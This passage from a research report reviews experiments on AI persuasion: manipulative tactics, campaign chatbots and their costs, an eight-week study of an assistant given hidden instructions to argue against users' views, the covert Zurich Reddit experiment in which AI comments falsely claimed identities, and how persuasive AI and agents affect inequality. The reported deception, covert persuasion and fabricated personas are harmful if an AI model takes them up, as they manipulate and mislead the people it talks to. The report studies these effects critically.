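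The researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative tactics on half of the people who talked to it, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency and making people doubt their own perceptions. For the other half, they instructed it not to deceive anyone or invent information. They recorded whether people changed their views and whether they would act on them, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

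In the policy conversations, the version told to manipulate used at least one of these tactics in 30.3 per cent of its replies, compared with 8.8 per cent for the other version. Both versions did better than the cards at changing views and getting people to sign a petition, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two.

Manipulation helped in some cases. In the investment task, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but not at reversing views or getting people to invest their own bonus. In the health task, it reversed more people's preferences than the other version did.

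In policy conversations, people were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged others or made people doubt what was going on around them. These are only correlations, because the model selected when to use each tactic and may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

Even the more restrained version kept its goal secret, so the study compares more manipulation with less, not with fully honest persuasion. People in India responded differently from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so results from the two Western countries may not apply everywhere. Still, a charity that refuses to frighten voters or make them feel guilty may give up less influence than it fears. But none of the participants had a relationship with the model, and Akbulut and colleagues name companionship and romance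 among the settings that still need testing.

### What each side knows about the other

A company that runs a chatbot can keep every conversation. Yazan and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Claude store information about users' backgrounds and tailor their answers to it. People also reveal a lot to chatbots. Participants in an experiment by Kirk and colleagues rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average. Gausen describes games in which 16,000 people had an incentive to withhold information from their partner if that partner was an AI. She reports that AI was still better than humans at getting the information.

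Users usually don't know what instructions a chatbot has, who wrote them or what it has stored. They also see only their own conversations, while the company can train a reward model on thousands. Ordinary users have no comparable record from which they could learn to resist persuasion. A chatbot trained this way doesn't need a personal file on a user, because it can use what worked on other people.

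Having an AI remember a particular person has shown less benefit so far. When Kirk and colleagues gave the AI access to earlier conversations, people clearly noticed, but it had little effect on how attached they became. People also rated relationship-seeking versions 13 points more personalised, even when those versions remembered nothing. An AI can therefore seem to know someone well just by being friendly.

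Future devices could give AI much more information about the people it tries to persuade. In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) expects assistants in smart glasses to see and hear what their wearers do, and virtual salespeople to read a customer's expression and adjust their pitch. This forecast assumes that such knowledge would be far more useful than the personal data in today's experiments.

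Users' ignorance of a chatbot's aim may increase its influence more than access to their personal data does. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, letting people read a campaign chatbot's instructions halved its effect. Hiding its aim seems to have helped that chatbot far more than personal data helped the models in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, though the studies differ too much for an exact comparison.

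## Does persuasion in experiments carry over to ordinary life?

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot, so nearly everyone assigned to a conversation has one. A campaign has to find people, get them to reply, and hope the conversation still matters to them when they vote. Even an AI that argues well will have little influence if hardly anyone wants to discuss politics with it.

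### From one conversation to a whole population

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of how much a persuader achieves overall:

total influence = people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose the campaign invites a million voters to discuss foreign aid with its chatbot, and 10,000 (1 per cent) accept. If each conversation moves opinions by 13.9 points, as AI did in Hackenburg and colleagues' first two experiments with debaters and laypeople, the average shift among everyone invited is only about 0.14 points. If about 14 per cent of the effect remains some months later, as it did in the researchers' follow-up, the average falls to about 0.02 points.

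An advertisement that reached more of the same voters could match the chatbot's immediate effect with a far less persuasive message. If 70 per cent of them watched it, it would need to move each viewer by only 0.2 points.

Doubling the share of people who accept a conversation has the same total effect as doubling the effect of each conversation, and it may be much easier. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that this is true of digital persuasion in general. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. The results for AI fit this pattern. AI moved opinions less than three times as far as random laypeople did, whereas a campaign with a million names on its contact list can reach a hundred times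 as many people as a charity with 10,000.

The formula leaves some things out. People who accept an invitation to discuss foreign aid probably follow politics closely, and such people tend to be harder to persuade, so the true average could be below 0.14 points. It could be higher if the people who change their minds then persuade their friends. An effect also only has to last until people act on it, so a campaign that talks to voters the day before an election loses little if the effect fades afterwards.

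### What it costs to start a conversation

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested how many people will talk to a political chatbot when they see an ordinary advertisement for it. The study began with two conventional experiments on more than 10,000 Americans. In one, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of this remained five weeks later. In the other, a chatbot was about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements.

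The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta inviting people to chat. Even when they offered $1 for a conversation, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (0.9 per cent) sent the chatbot at least two messages, so the 1 per cent in the example above is realistic. Text messages may get a slightly higher response rate, since Tadepalli reports that 1.7 per cent of the voters targeted by one campaign's chatbots in 2026 replied.

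Chen and colleagues used these results to estimate the cost of persuading one voter. They divided the cost of each viewing or conversation by the share of people they expected it to persuade for at least a month.

| Method | Cost per viewing or conversation | Share persuaded | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |
| Chatbot, with an advertisement on Meta | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
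| Chatbot, with an advertisement on Meta offering $1 | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Chatbot, with people recruited through Prolific | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |

Simon, citing the published version of the article, gives a range of $48 to $75 for chatbots. Either way, chatbots look cheaper than advertisements, but this depends almost entirely on how much of each effect is assumed to survive outside an experiment. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive. The median answer was 14 per cent, but the researchers used the lowest, 1 per cent, because real campaigns usually have very small effects and experts tend to overestimate them. They assumed that the chatbot's effect would survive in full.

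With the median answer instead, the advertisement would persuade 0.7 per cent of viewers and cost about $7 for each person persuaded, roughly a tenth of the chatbot's cost on Meta. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14 per cent of its original size, it would cost more than $500 per voter persuaded. That may be too pessimistic, because someone who chooses to reply to a chatbot is more attentive than someone waiting for a video to start. But Chen and colleagues also found signs in the transcripts that people on Meta were less persuadable or less willing to engage than those on Prolific. Their estimates therefore don't establish which method is cheaper.

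The finding that few people are willing to take part is more certain. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. Showing the paid advertisement to half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, again assuming that the effect doesn't shrink outside the experiment. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models would probably persuade more of the people who reply, but they wouldn't reach the 99 per cent who don't reply.

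### Real elections

The experiments so far mostly used issues that people had little reason to think about at the time. Lin and colleagues instead tested AI on voters during election campaigns, when people have already heard most of the arguments. Their main experiment took place before the 2024 American presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 participants exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

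The conversations raised support for the AI's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and roughly a third of this increase remained a month later. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) gives a figure of nearly 4 points, which seems to refer to Trump supporters who talked to the AI that backed Harris. The AI had more effect on people who opposed its candidate than on those who already supported that candidate.

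The effects were larger elsewhere. AI moved opposition voters by around ten points before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, according to Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads*. Petrova reports that in Massachusetts, where voters were deciding whether to legalise psychedelic drugs, an AI arguing for legalisation raised support among sceptics by nearly 15 points. Party labels gave voters less guidance on that question, and most had probably thought about it less than about Trump.

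Facts and evidence were important here too. The AI's effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped it from using them. They told every chatbot to stick to the truth, but those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

These results are evidence that AI can persuade people even about matters they care about. But they also suggest a lower figure for the formula. If 1 per cent of American voters accepted a conversation that shifted their views by 2.5 points, the average shift across all voters would be 0.025 points, less than a fifth of the earlier estimate. Vargiu and Nai note that AI still did better than political advertising usually does, but this compares people who had a conversation with people who saw an advertisement, and leaves out those whom a campaign tried and failed to reach.

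The setting was also only partly realistic. The elections were real, but the participants were paid, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that they knew the AI would try to persuade them. Knowing this may have made them more careful than people who come across a political chatbot by accident.

### Petitions and donations

People can give an opinion in a survey without having to act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, an AI tried to persuade each person to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. Conversations lasted about seven minutes. To sign, people had to visit a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive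 emails from the organisation behind the petition.

In the first experiment, people who talked to the persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign the petition than a control group who chatted about a neutral subject. In the second, with newer models and different instructions, they were 19.7 points more likely. That is about 13 to 20 extra signatures for every hundred conversations. In the first experiment, people also donated an average of 8 pence more to the organisation behind the petition. In the second, when they had 25 pence to assign to a charity, they were 6.1 points more likely to choose that organisation.

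The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, a moderate link could have gone unnoticed. But telling the AI to give facts about the issue, which was among the best ways to change opinions, raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight versions. Telling it to have people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting it combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7.

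The AI also changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the signatures it gained came mostly from people who already did. A persuader can therefore get many people to act without changing many minds. Supporters are probably also more willing to answer a message, so the share who engage may be much higher when a charity writes to its own members than when it writes to strangers.

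Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects on petition signing were similar to, and often larger than, those in earlier studies of canvassing and direct messages. However, some of those studies took place in the field, while in this one the researchers paid participants for their attention. The actions were also easy, and someone who will sign a petition after a seven-minute conversation may not go to a demonstration or get vaccinated. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle to using AI this way may be getting people into the conversation.

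### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

People don't need to be invited to talk to an assistant they already use every day. It could slip in an argument when the user mentions a related subject. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested this under everyday conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026).

They built their own assistant, which could search the web, write code and talk aloud, and ran it on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who first spent four weeks getting used to it. People who already used another AI could ask it for a summary of their preferences and give this to the new assistant. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks:

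- The stealth group had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.
- The control group had the same assistant without these instructions.
- The single-conversation group also had the ordinary assistant, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

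The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. They chose basic income as the topic because few Americans have firm views on it and it connects easily to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. The stealth assistant could mention basic income at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally.

Opportunities to persuade were rarer than the researchers expected. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had come across basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and put suggested questions about money on the home page. By the end, 60 per cent of the stealth group had seen basic income mentioned at least once, but it came up in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

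The stealth assistant moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069. One open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. To illustrate these effects, the researchers treated one question as a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month. The stealth assistant would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

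Low exposure explains only part of the difference. Being in the stealth group raised people's chance of hearing the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. If those who heard it had changed their minds as much as people in the open conversation did (0.36 standard deviations), the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. The actual average was 0.034, less than a fifth of that. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who heard the argument only because they were in the stealth group was 0.068, which is roughly 0.034 divided by 0.51.

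| Type of persuasion | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| Stealth, averaged over everyone in the group | 0.034 |
| Stealth, estimated for people who heard the argument because of it | 0.068 |
| Stealth, among people with an opening in the day before the final survey | 0.099 |
| Researchers told people to discuss social media with the assistant, which secretly favoured it | 0.168 |
| One open conversation about basic income | 0.36 |

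The most likely explanation is that a passing remark is much less persuasive than an argument. Sentences that mentioned basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey, since it was larger among people who had recently had a conversation in which the subject could come up. That comparison is weaker evidence, because people's own behaviour determined whether they were in that group. Repetition didn't noticeably increase persuasion. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose conversations had offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

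An open conversation moved opinions among the platform's users by 0.36 standard deviations. The same models had much larger effects in a separate test on Prolific, where one conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. People who take surveys for money may be easier to persuade than other voters, though the two tests also differed in other ways.

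The formula makes the stealth result look less negligible, because the 0.034 is an average over everyone in the group, including people who never encountered the argument. If a campaign openly invited the same people to a conversation with an effect of 0.36 and only 1 per cent accepted, the average effect would be 0.0036, about a tenth as large. About 9 per cent would have to accept for the campaign to match eight weeks of stealth. An assistant's owner can reach every user without asking, which no ordinary campaign can do. But real users aren't paid to have ten conversations a week, so their assistants may have even fewer chances to raise a given subject.

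The stealth group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They did not use it less during the study, but they were being paid. A company that tried stealth persuasion in the real world might lose customers.

The study's results may not carry over to other issues, platforms and users. They could overstate the effect on a subject such as abortion, on which people have firmer views and which came up in only 0.04 per cent of conversations. They could understate it for an assistant that someone has trusted for years, or for one that its developer has trained, not just instructed, to persuade. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. Velez and colleagues tested hidden remarks about one policy, so their experiment can't rule out larger effects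 from an assistant that slants its answers on hundreds of subjects, although auditors would have more chances to catch such an assistant.

### The case that little is happening

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked well outside experiments, its effects should be visible by now. He points to the American midterm elections of November 2026, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it by Republicans. If the advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, Democrats did about four points better than predicted in important races.

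This is evidence against a very large effect from AI-generated advertisements, but it is little evidence about conversations, because viewers can't argue with an advertisement. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and an error of four points would easily hide a shift of 0.14. The result therefore doesn't show whether AI had no effect or the small effect that the formula predicts.

Tadepalli also cites influence campaigns run from countries such as Russia, China and Iran. OpenAI's first report on the misuse of its models covered five operations and rated each one's spread on a six-point scale. None scored above 2. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts, presumably because nobody else was replying. The operators had a fluent model and were willing to lie, but they still had no audience.

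Tadepalli thinks experiments show persuasion on "easy-mode", because participants volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trustworthy source, and the AI can write them long, coherent paragraphs. Simon also sees attention as the main obstacle, and adds that shifting a view someone already holds is harder still. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about online information as a whole, predicting that most people will go on consuming little political news and that AI is more likely to reinforce existing patterns of exposure than to transform them.

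So far, chatbots have had few natural opportunities to discuss a candidate. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of conversations with Claude in the United States in late September 2026, about six weeks before the midterms. About 0.5 per cent of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for advice on how to vote. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up about 5.75 per cent.

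Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, also doubts that AI has had large effects on the world, but is less sure what to conclude. People may not yet be using all the persuasive ability of current models. It is also harder to tell how good AI is at persuasion than at mathematics or hacking, so the apparent lack of real-world effects could mean AI is less persuasive than the experiments suggest, or that few people are using it well.

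### Slow adoption and hidden use

One reply to the sceptics is that it is too early to tell. The experiments in which AI beat expert persuaders date from late 2025 and 2026, and only a few campaigns used chatbots to text voters in the midterms. New campaign methods take time to spread because staff have to learn them and lawyers must approve them. Chen and colleagues, who found little threat from the chatbots of early 2025, expect the risk to grow as models improve and more people use them. Velez and colleagues also accept that opportunities for persuasion may increase as people use AI in more of their daily lives.

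This is plausible, but it is a forecast, and it depends on people's habits changing as well as models improving. Someone who ignores political messages today may keep ignoring them when a better model writes them. The forecast is more convincing for assistants, because people open them for their own reasons and a developer doesn't need to win their attention each time.

Another reply is that successful covert persuasion would be hard to see. OpenAI's report covers only the operations the company caught, which may have been less skilful than those it missed. Outsiders also can't observe private conversations as they can advertisements or public posts. But the lack of evidence is just as consistent with there being nothing to find, so this argument alone can't support a belief in large effects. An operation large enough to move a national election by several points would also have to reach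 millions of people, some of whom would probably notice and complain.

Velez and colleagues point out that a shift as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

The best evidence that hidden AI persuasion can work on real people comes from a study that should not have been run the way it was. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) explains that the system generated 16 possible replies to each post, had a language model compare them, and published the winner after a random delay. In some cases, another model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

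Forum users award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view. By the researchers' own count, the AI comments received deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The rate was 18 per cent for personalised comments and 17 per cent for comments without personal information, so here too personal data seems to have added very little.

These numbers are striking, and nobody had paid the users or told them they were in an experiment. But the forum attracts people who want to hear the other side, so the AI did not face the attention problem that Simon and Tadepalli describe. Users also give up nothing by awarding a delta, and the researchers did not check whether people still held their new opinions a month later. They excluded posts that users later deleted, which were more than half of the total. The University of Melbourne's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* criticises the study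 for having no controls for bots, trolls or deleted posts, and suggests that the AI may sometimes have been persuading other AIs.

Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the 1,532 comments that moderators later released and found that in 43 per cent of them the AI falsely claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnic background or a traumatic experience. Readers could check an argument about the law but not a stranger's claim to have been raped, which people on that forum would normally have taken seriously. Linch considers the deception part of what makes the study realistic, because people who use AI for harmful persuasion will lie too.

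The experiment also gives some support to the argument about hidden use. The researchers ran 34 accounts for four months, and the forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them after it ended, which an operator who wanted to stay hidden would not have done.

The researchers never asked the users for consent, and knew the forum banned AI-written comments. They apologised for breaking the rule, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it. They said they had checked every comment for harm. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at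 Cornell, worried that users would stop trusting that they were talking to people, and the forum can't work without that trust.

The University of Zurich's oversight was weak. Its ethics committee had recommended that the researchers inform participants "as much as possible" and follow Reddit's rules, Swissinfo reports. But 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* quotes a spokesperson as saying that such recommendations are not legally binding. The researchers did not seek approval when they began personalising replies, according to the University of Melbourne. Zurich gave the lead researcher a formal warning but initially told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that blocking publication would be disproportionate. It later said that the researcher had left the university before the study began.

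Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. Outsiders can read the comments, but the public archive doesn't show which model or method produced each one, so they can't find out why the successful ones worked. Other researchers could test similar systems on volunteers, but volunteers would know that someone may be trying to change their minds, which is the problem the secrecy was meant to avoid.

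## Does cheap persuasion favour those who already have power?

Even if AI persuades people in ordinary life, it widens inequality only if those who are already ahead gain more from it than their rivals do. How much a group gains from using AI to persuade depends on what was limiting its influence. AI helps a lot if the group has an audience but too few people to talk to them, or a good case but nobody who can write it up. It helps much less if nobody is listening to the group.

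### Two campaigns with the same AI

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, professional canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points per conversation, and AI moved them by 12.8. Suppose a rich campaign can hold 10,000 conversations and a poor one 1,000. Each side's total effect is its number of conversations multiplied by the average number of points moved per conversation.

| Who uses AI | Rich campaign | Poor campaign | Ratio | Gap |
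|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 69,000 | 6,900 | 10 to 1 | 62,100 |
| Both | 128,000 | 12,800 | 10 to 1 | 115,200 |
| Only the rich campaign | 128,000 | 6,900 | 18.6 to 1 | 121,100 |
| Only the poor campaign | 69,000 | 12,800 | 5.4 to 1 | 56,200 |

If both campaigns use AI, the rich one still has ten times as much influence, but the absolute gap nearly doubles. The rich campaign therefore benefits when the two compete for the same public, even though its rival has the same tool. The poor campaign does best when only it uses AI, and even then it has less than a fifth of its rival's influence.

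If canvassers and AI both lose the same proportion of their effect outside experiments, the gaps shrink but the ratios stay the same.

Both campaigns in the table have equally good canvassers. If the poor campaign instead relies on volunteers only as persuasive as the random laypeople (4.7 points), the rich campaign starts with a lead of 14.7 to 1, and AI cuts it to 10 to 1 by removing the difference in skill.

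### When labour is no longer the limit

AI can hold as many conversations as people will join, so a poor campaign that uses it is no longer limited by its volunteers' time. Suppose 3,000 people are willing to talk to the poor campaign, but its volunteers have time for only 1,000. The rich campaign already employs enough canvassers for the 10,000 people who will talk to it. If both switch to AI, the poor campaign triples its conversations and the rich one gains none. The ratio between them falls from 10 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1, and the gap shrinks from 9,000 conversations to 7,000.

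But the rich campaign also saves its canvassers' wages, while the poor one saves nothing because its volunteers worked for free. If wages came to $10 a conversation, the rich campaign now has $100,000 to spend on finding more people. Chen and colleagues put the cost of a chatbot conversation that began with an advertisement on Meta at $3.68, so the campaign could buy about 27,000 more conversations. The ratio would then rise from the original 10 to 1 to about 12 to 1, leaving the poor campaign further behind.

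Companies that sell AI to campaigns advertise this saving. Subtext, a text-messaging company, promotes an AI product as a way for super PACs to move money from overheads to media spending. Super PACs are American groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

A rich campaign eventually runs out of people to invite. If 1 per cent reply, 37,000 conversations require 3.7 million invitations, which is more than the number of voters in many American states. In a school board election, both sides might be able to afford to text every voter, so extra money would buy little. Cheap AI labour should therefore help poor candidates most in small contests. In UC Irvine's *New California platform uses AI to help campaigns better reach voters* (2026), Louis DeSipio, an elections expert, also expects AI to help people considering a run for school board or city council, since local candidates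 rarely have high-powered consultants.

### Covert operations with fewer staff

Labour also limits covert influence operations, in which a government or other organisation secretly tries to sway a public debate. A traditional troll farm pays people to run fake accounts. These workers have to write fluently in the audience's language, and reusing text to save time makes them easier to catch. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, expected language models to remove the need for much of this labour.

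With cheaper text, a government that already runs troll farms could run larger operations for the same money. But cheap text also lets in groups that could never have paid for a troll farm. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, expect covert influence, which has needed a lot of capital, to open up to domestic groups, lobbyists and smaller states. This would spread influence among more deployers, but mainly among those willing to deceive people, since a charity that always says who it is would gain nothing from cheaper fake accounts.

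### Differences in the quality and number of agents

Equal access to a chatbot may not mean equal access to AI. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, consider AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. They describe three kinds of inequality:

- Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all, which depends on the law and on the person's money, language and skills.
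- Quality covers how well the agent reasons, how fast and reliable it is, and which tools and data it can use.
- Quantity is how many agents someone can run at once.

Cheap chatbots mostly make AI available to more people. A rich campaign could still run hundreds of agents that test messages, answer voters and flood public consultations with submissions. Sharp and colleagues compare this to directing a workforce rather than using a better tool. They expect that most people will have basic agents but that inequality will persist in the most valuable uses, because companies charge more for stronger models and heavier use.

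Several weaker agents can sometimes outperform a single stronger one, which helps people who can't afford the best. When agents are very similar, their work overlaps and each new one adds less, so a rich campaign may gain little from its hundredth agent. Sharp and colleagues also describe how grassroots groups could use agents to draft policy proposals and manage campaigns. Their argument is largely a forecast, since few people were using capable agents this way at the time.

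### People with weaker agents got worse deals

Bargaining provides some direct evidence on quality. In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, let AI agents trade their belongings for them. Each agent had $100 to spend and could not consult its owner during the week of trading. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes four parallel versions of this market. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

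For the same item, Opus charged $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference is more than 10 per cent of the average price, which was about $20. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices, so people could not make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions.

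The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If people can't tell that their agent is weak, they have little reason to switch to a better one. The experiment was small, though, and the traders were colleagues. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it charges more for its stronger models.

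An earlier simulation suggests that sellers may benefit more than buyers from more capable models. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models bargained with one another over the prices of 50 products, including cars, electronics and homes. More capable models generally got better prices on either side, but the seller's model mattered more. Changing the buyer's model shifted the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model shifted it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

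If newer models show the same pattern, a shop gains more from a good agent than its customers do, and it can often afford a better one. But the models tested are now old, and no real money changed hands. Bargaining is also only a partial guide to political persuasion, because voters do not usually send an agent to argue with a campaign's chatbot.

### Cheap models may be persuasive enough

Model quality may matter less when AI is used to persuade people. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) reports that the leading models of the time were barely more persuasive than models at least ten times smaller. That study tested single messages from models that had not been trained specifically to persuade, but a small model with such training has also matched a much larger commercial one in conversation.

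This helps poorer deployers because many small models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them without the developer's permission. But running them still takes computers and engineering. Sharp and colleagues point out that these then become the scarce resources, and richer organisations have more of both. A small charity may find it easier to pay a company for access to its model, but it then depends on that company.

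A poorly funded campaign can probably get an AI persuader nearly as good as its rival's. Hiring an equally good team of professionals would have been much harder.

### Complaints written with AI

The best evidence that AI can reduce inequality comes from a setting where nobody has to compete for an audience. Americans in a dispute with a bank or lender can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a government agency, which passes the complaint to the company. Complaints from rich and poor people alike reach the company, but a rich person may be better at writing one or know someone who is.

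*The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analysed 1.13 million of these complaints from 2015 to 2024. A detection program classed almost none as AI-written before ChatGPT came out, and 9.8 per cent by March 2024. After ChatGPT's release, companies granted relief, such as a payment, for 49.3 per cent of the complaints that were probably AI-written and 39.9 per cent of those that were probably human-written.

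People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so this comparison can't show that AI made the difference. The researchers therefore used two instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether people use AI but should not otherwise affect the outcome. These were the share of households in an area with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. With this method, they estimated that AI use raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95 per cent interval 4.9 to 8.9).

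The estimate is wrong if these features of an area affect relief for some other reason. Shin and colleagues took account of income, education and what each complaint was about, and found no significant link between the two features and relief before people had ChatGPT. They also ran experiments in which 1,010 Americans acted as complaint handlers. AI-edited complaints did better than originals with the same facts, apparently because they were clearer and more professional.

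AI also seems to have helped people who needed it. In the first months, its use was highest in areas where more people spoke another language at home. The researchers call AI an "equalizer" because people who would otherwise have been less likely to get relief were more likely to use it.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, found a similar but weaker pattern using a different detection method. By late 2024, AI had helped write about 19.9 per cent of complaint text in areas with fewer graduates and 17.4 per cent in areas with more. But less urban areas lagged, at 10.9 per cent compared with 18.2 per cent in highly urban ones. These figures are for whole areas, so the people using AI in a less educated area may be its better-educated residents.

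Smaller and younger organisations have also taken up AI quickly. Among small firms, those founded after 2015 used it for 10 to 15 per cent of the text in some kinds of job advertisement, while those founded before 1980 mostly stayed below 5 per cent. But established companies use it too. Liang and colleagues estimate that AI wrote or heavily edited about 24 per cent of the text on one corporate press-release service.

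The advantage for consumers may not last. A polished complaint may stand out partly because many others are hard to follow, and it will stop standing out once everyone uses AI. Companies can also use AI to draft their refusals. People who previously could not explain what had gone wrong should keep some of the benefit, because complaint handlers can't fix a problem they don't understand.

### Pooling many small voices

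The charity's supporters do have to compete for attention, and acting together is one way to get it. Kunst and colleagues examine software that helps people do this, and call its use "cyborg propaganda". An organiser sends out an instruction, such as "oppose this tax bill". AI writes each supporter a different post in their own style, which they publish from their real account. The software tracks how people react so that the organiser can adjust the next instruction.

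Software that writes comments for users to post already exists. Kunst and colleagues cite an investigation into one such platform, LogiVote, which has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

AI could plausibly give power to people who lack it. Residents who oppose a company's plans may each have a few dozen followers, while the company can buy advertisements and pay influencers. If the residents use AI to coordinate, they can pool the attention they each get, much as workers pool their bargaining power in a union. AI also helps people who have an opinion but not the skill to argue for it. Under an authoritarian government, thousands of people could post criticism at the same moment, so that no one has to risk going first.

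Kunst and colleagues think this case holds only under four conditions. Poor groups must be able to use the software on much the same terms as rich ones. Participants must be able to see who is behind an instruction and who is paying for it. Participants must also be able to make real changes to the posts. The organiser must be identifiable and follow the same disclosure rules as other political spenders. They think the commercial products meet none of these conditions and that the technology "rewards deep pockets".

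Their argument is stronger on secrecy than on cost. Readers who see a thousand differently worded posts will assume a thousand people each decided independently to speak up. If one organiser prompted them all, that is manipulation as this report defines it, even if every poster sincerely agrees. On cost, Kunst and colleagues themselves expect AI to make such software cheap to build, which would help poor groups get it. The expensive part is recruiting people to post. A popular movement with little money may already have thousands of willing members, whereas a rich lobby might have to pay people to post.

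The technology could favour groups with many supporters over groups with few, which is a different inequality from the one between rich and poor. The evidence doesn't settle which effect is larger. Kunst and colleagues rely partly on what vendors say about their own products. They argue for regulation because of the design's risks, and don't claim that these campaigns change minds.

### Who uses persuasive AI now

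Some American campaigns used AI to text voters before the midterm elections of November 2026. Usually a person writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. In July, NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* reported that Convos, one of the companies selling this service, had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was about halfway to its 2026 target of more than 100.

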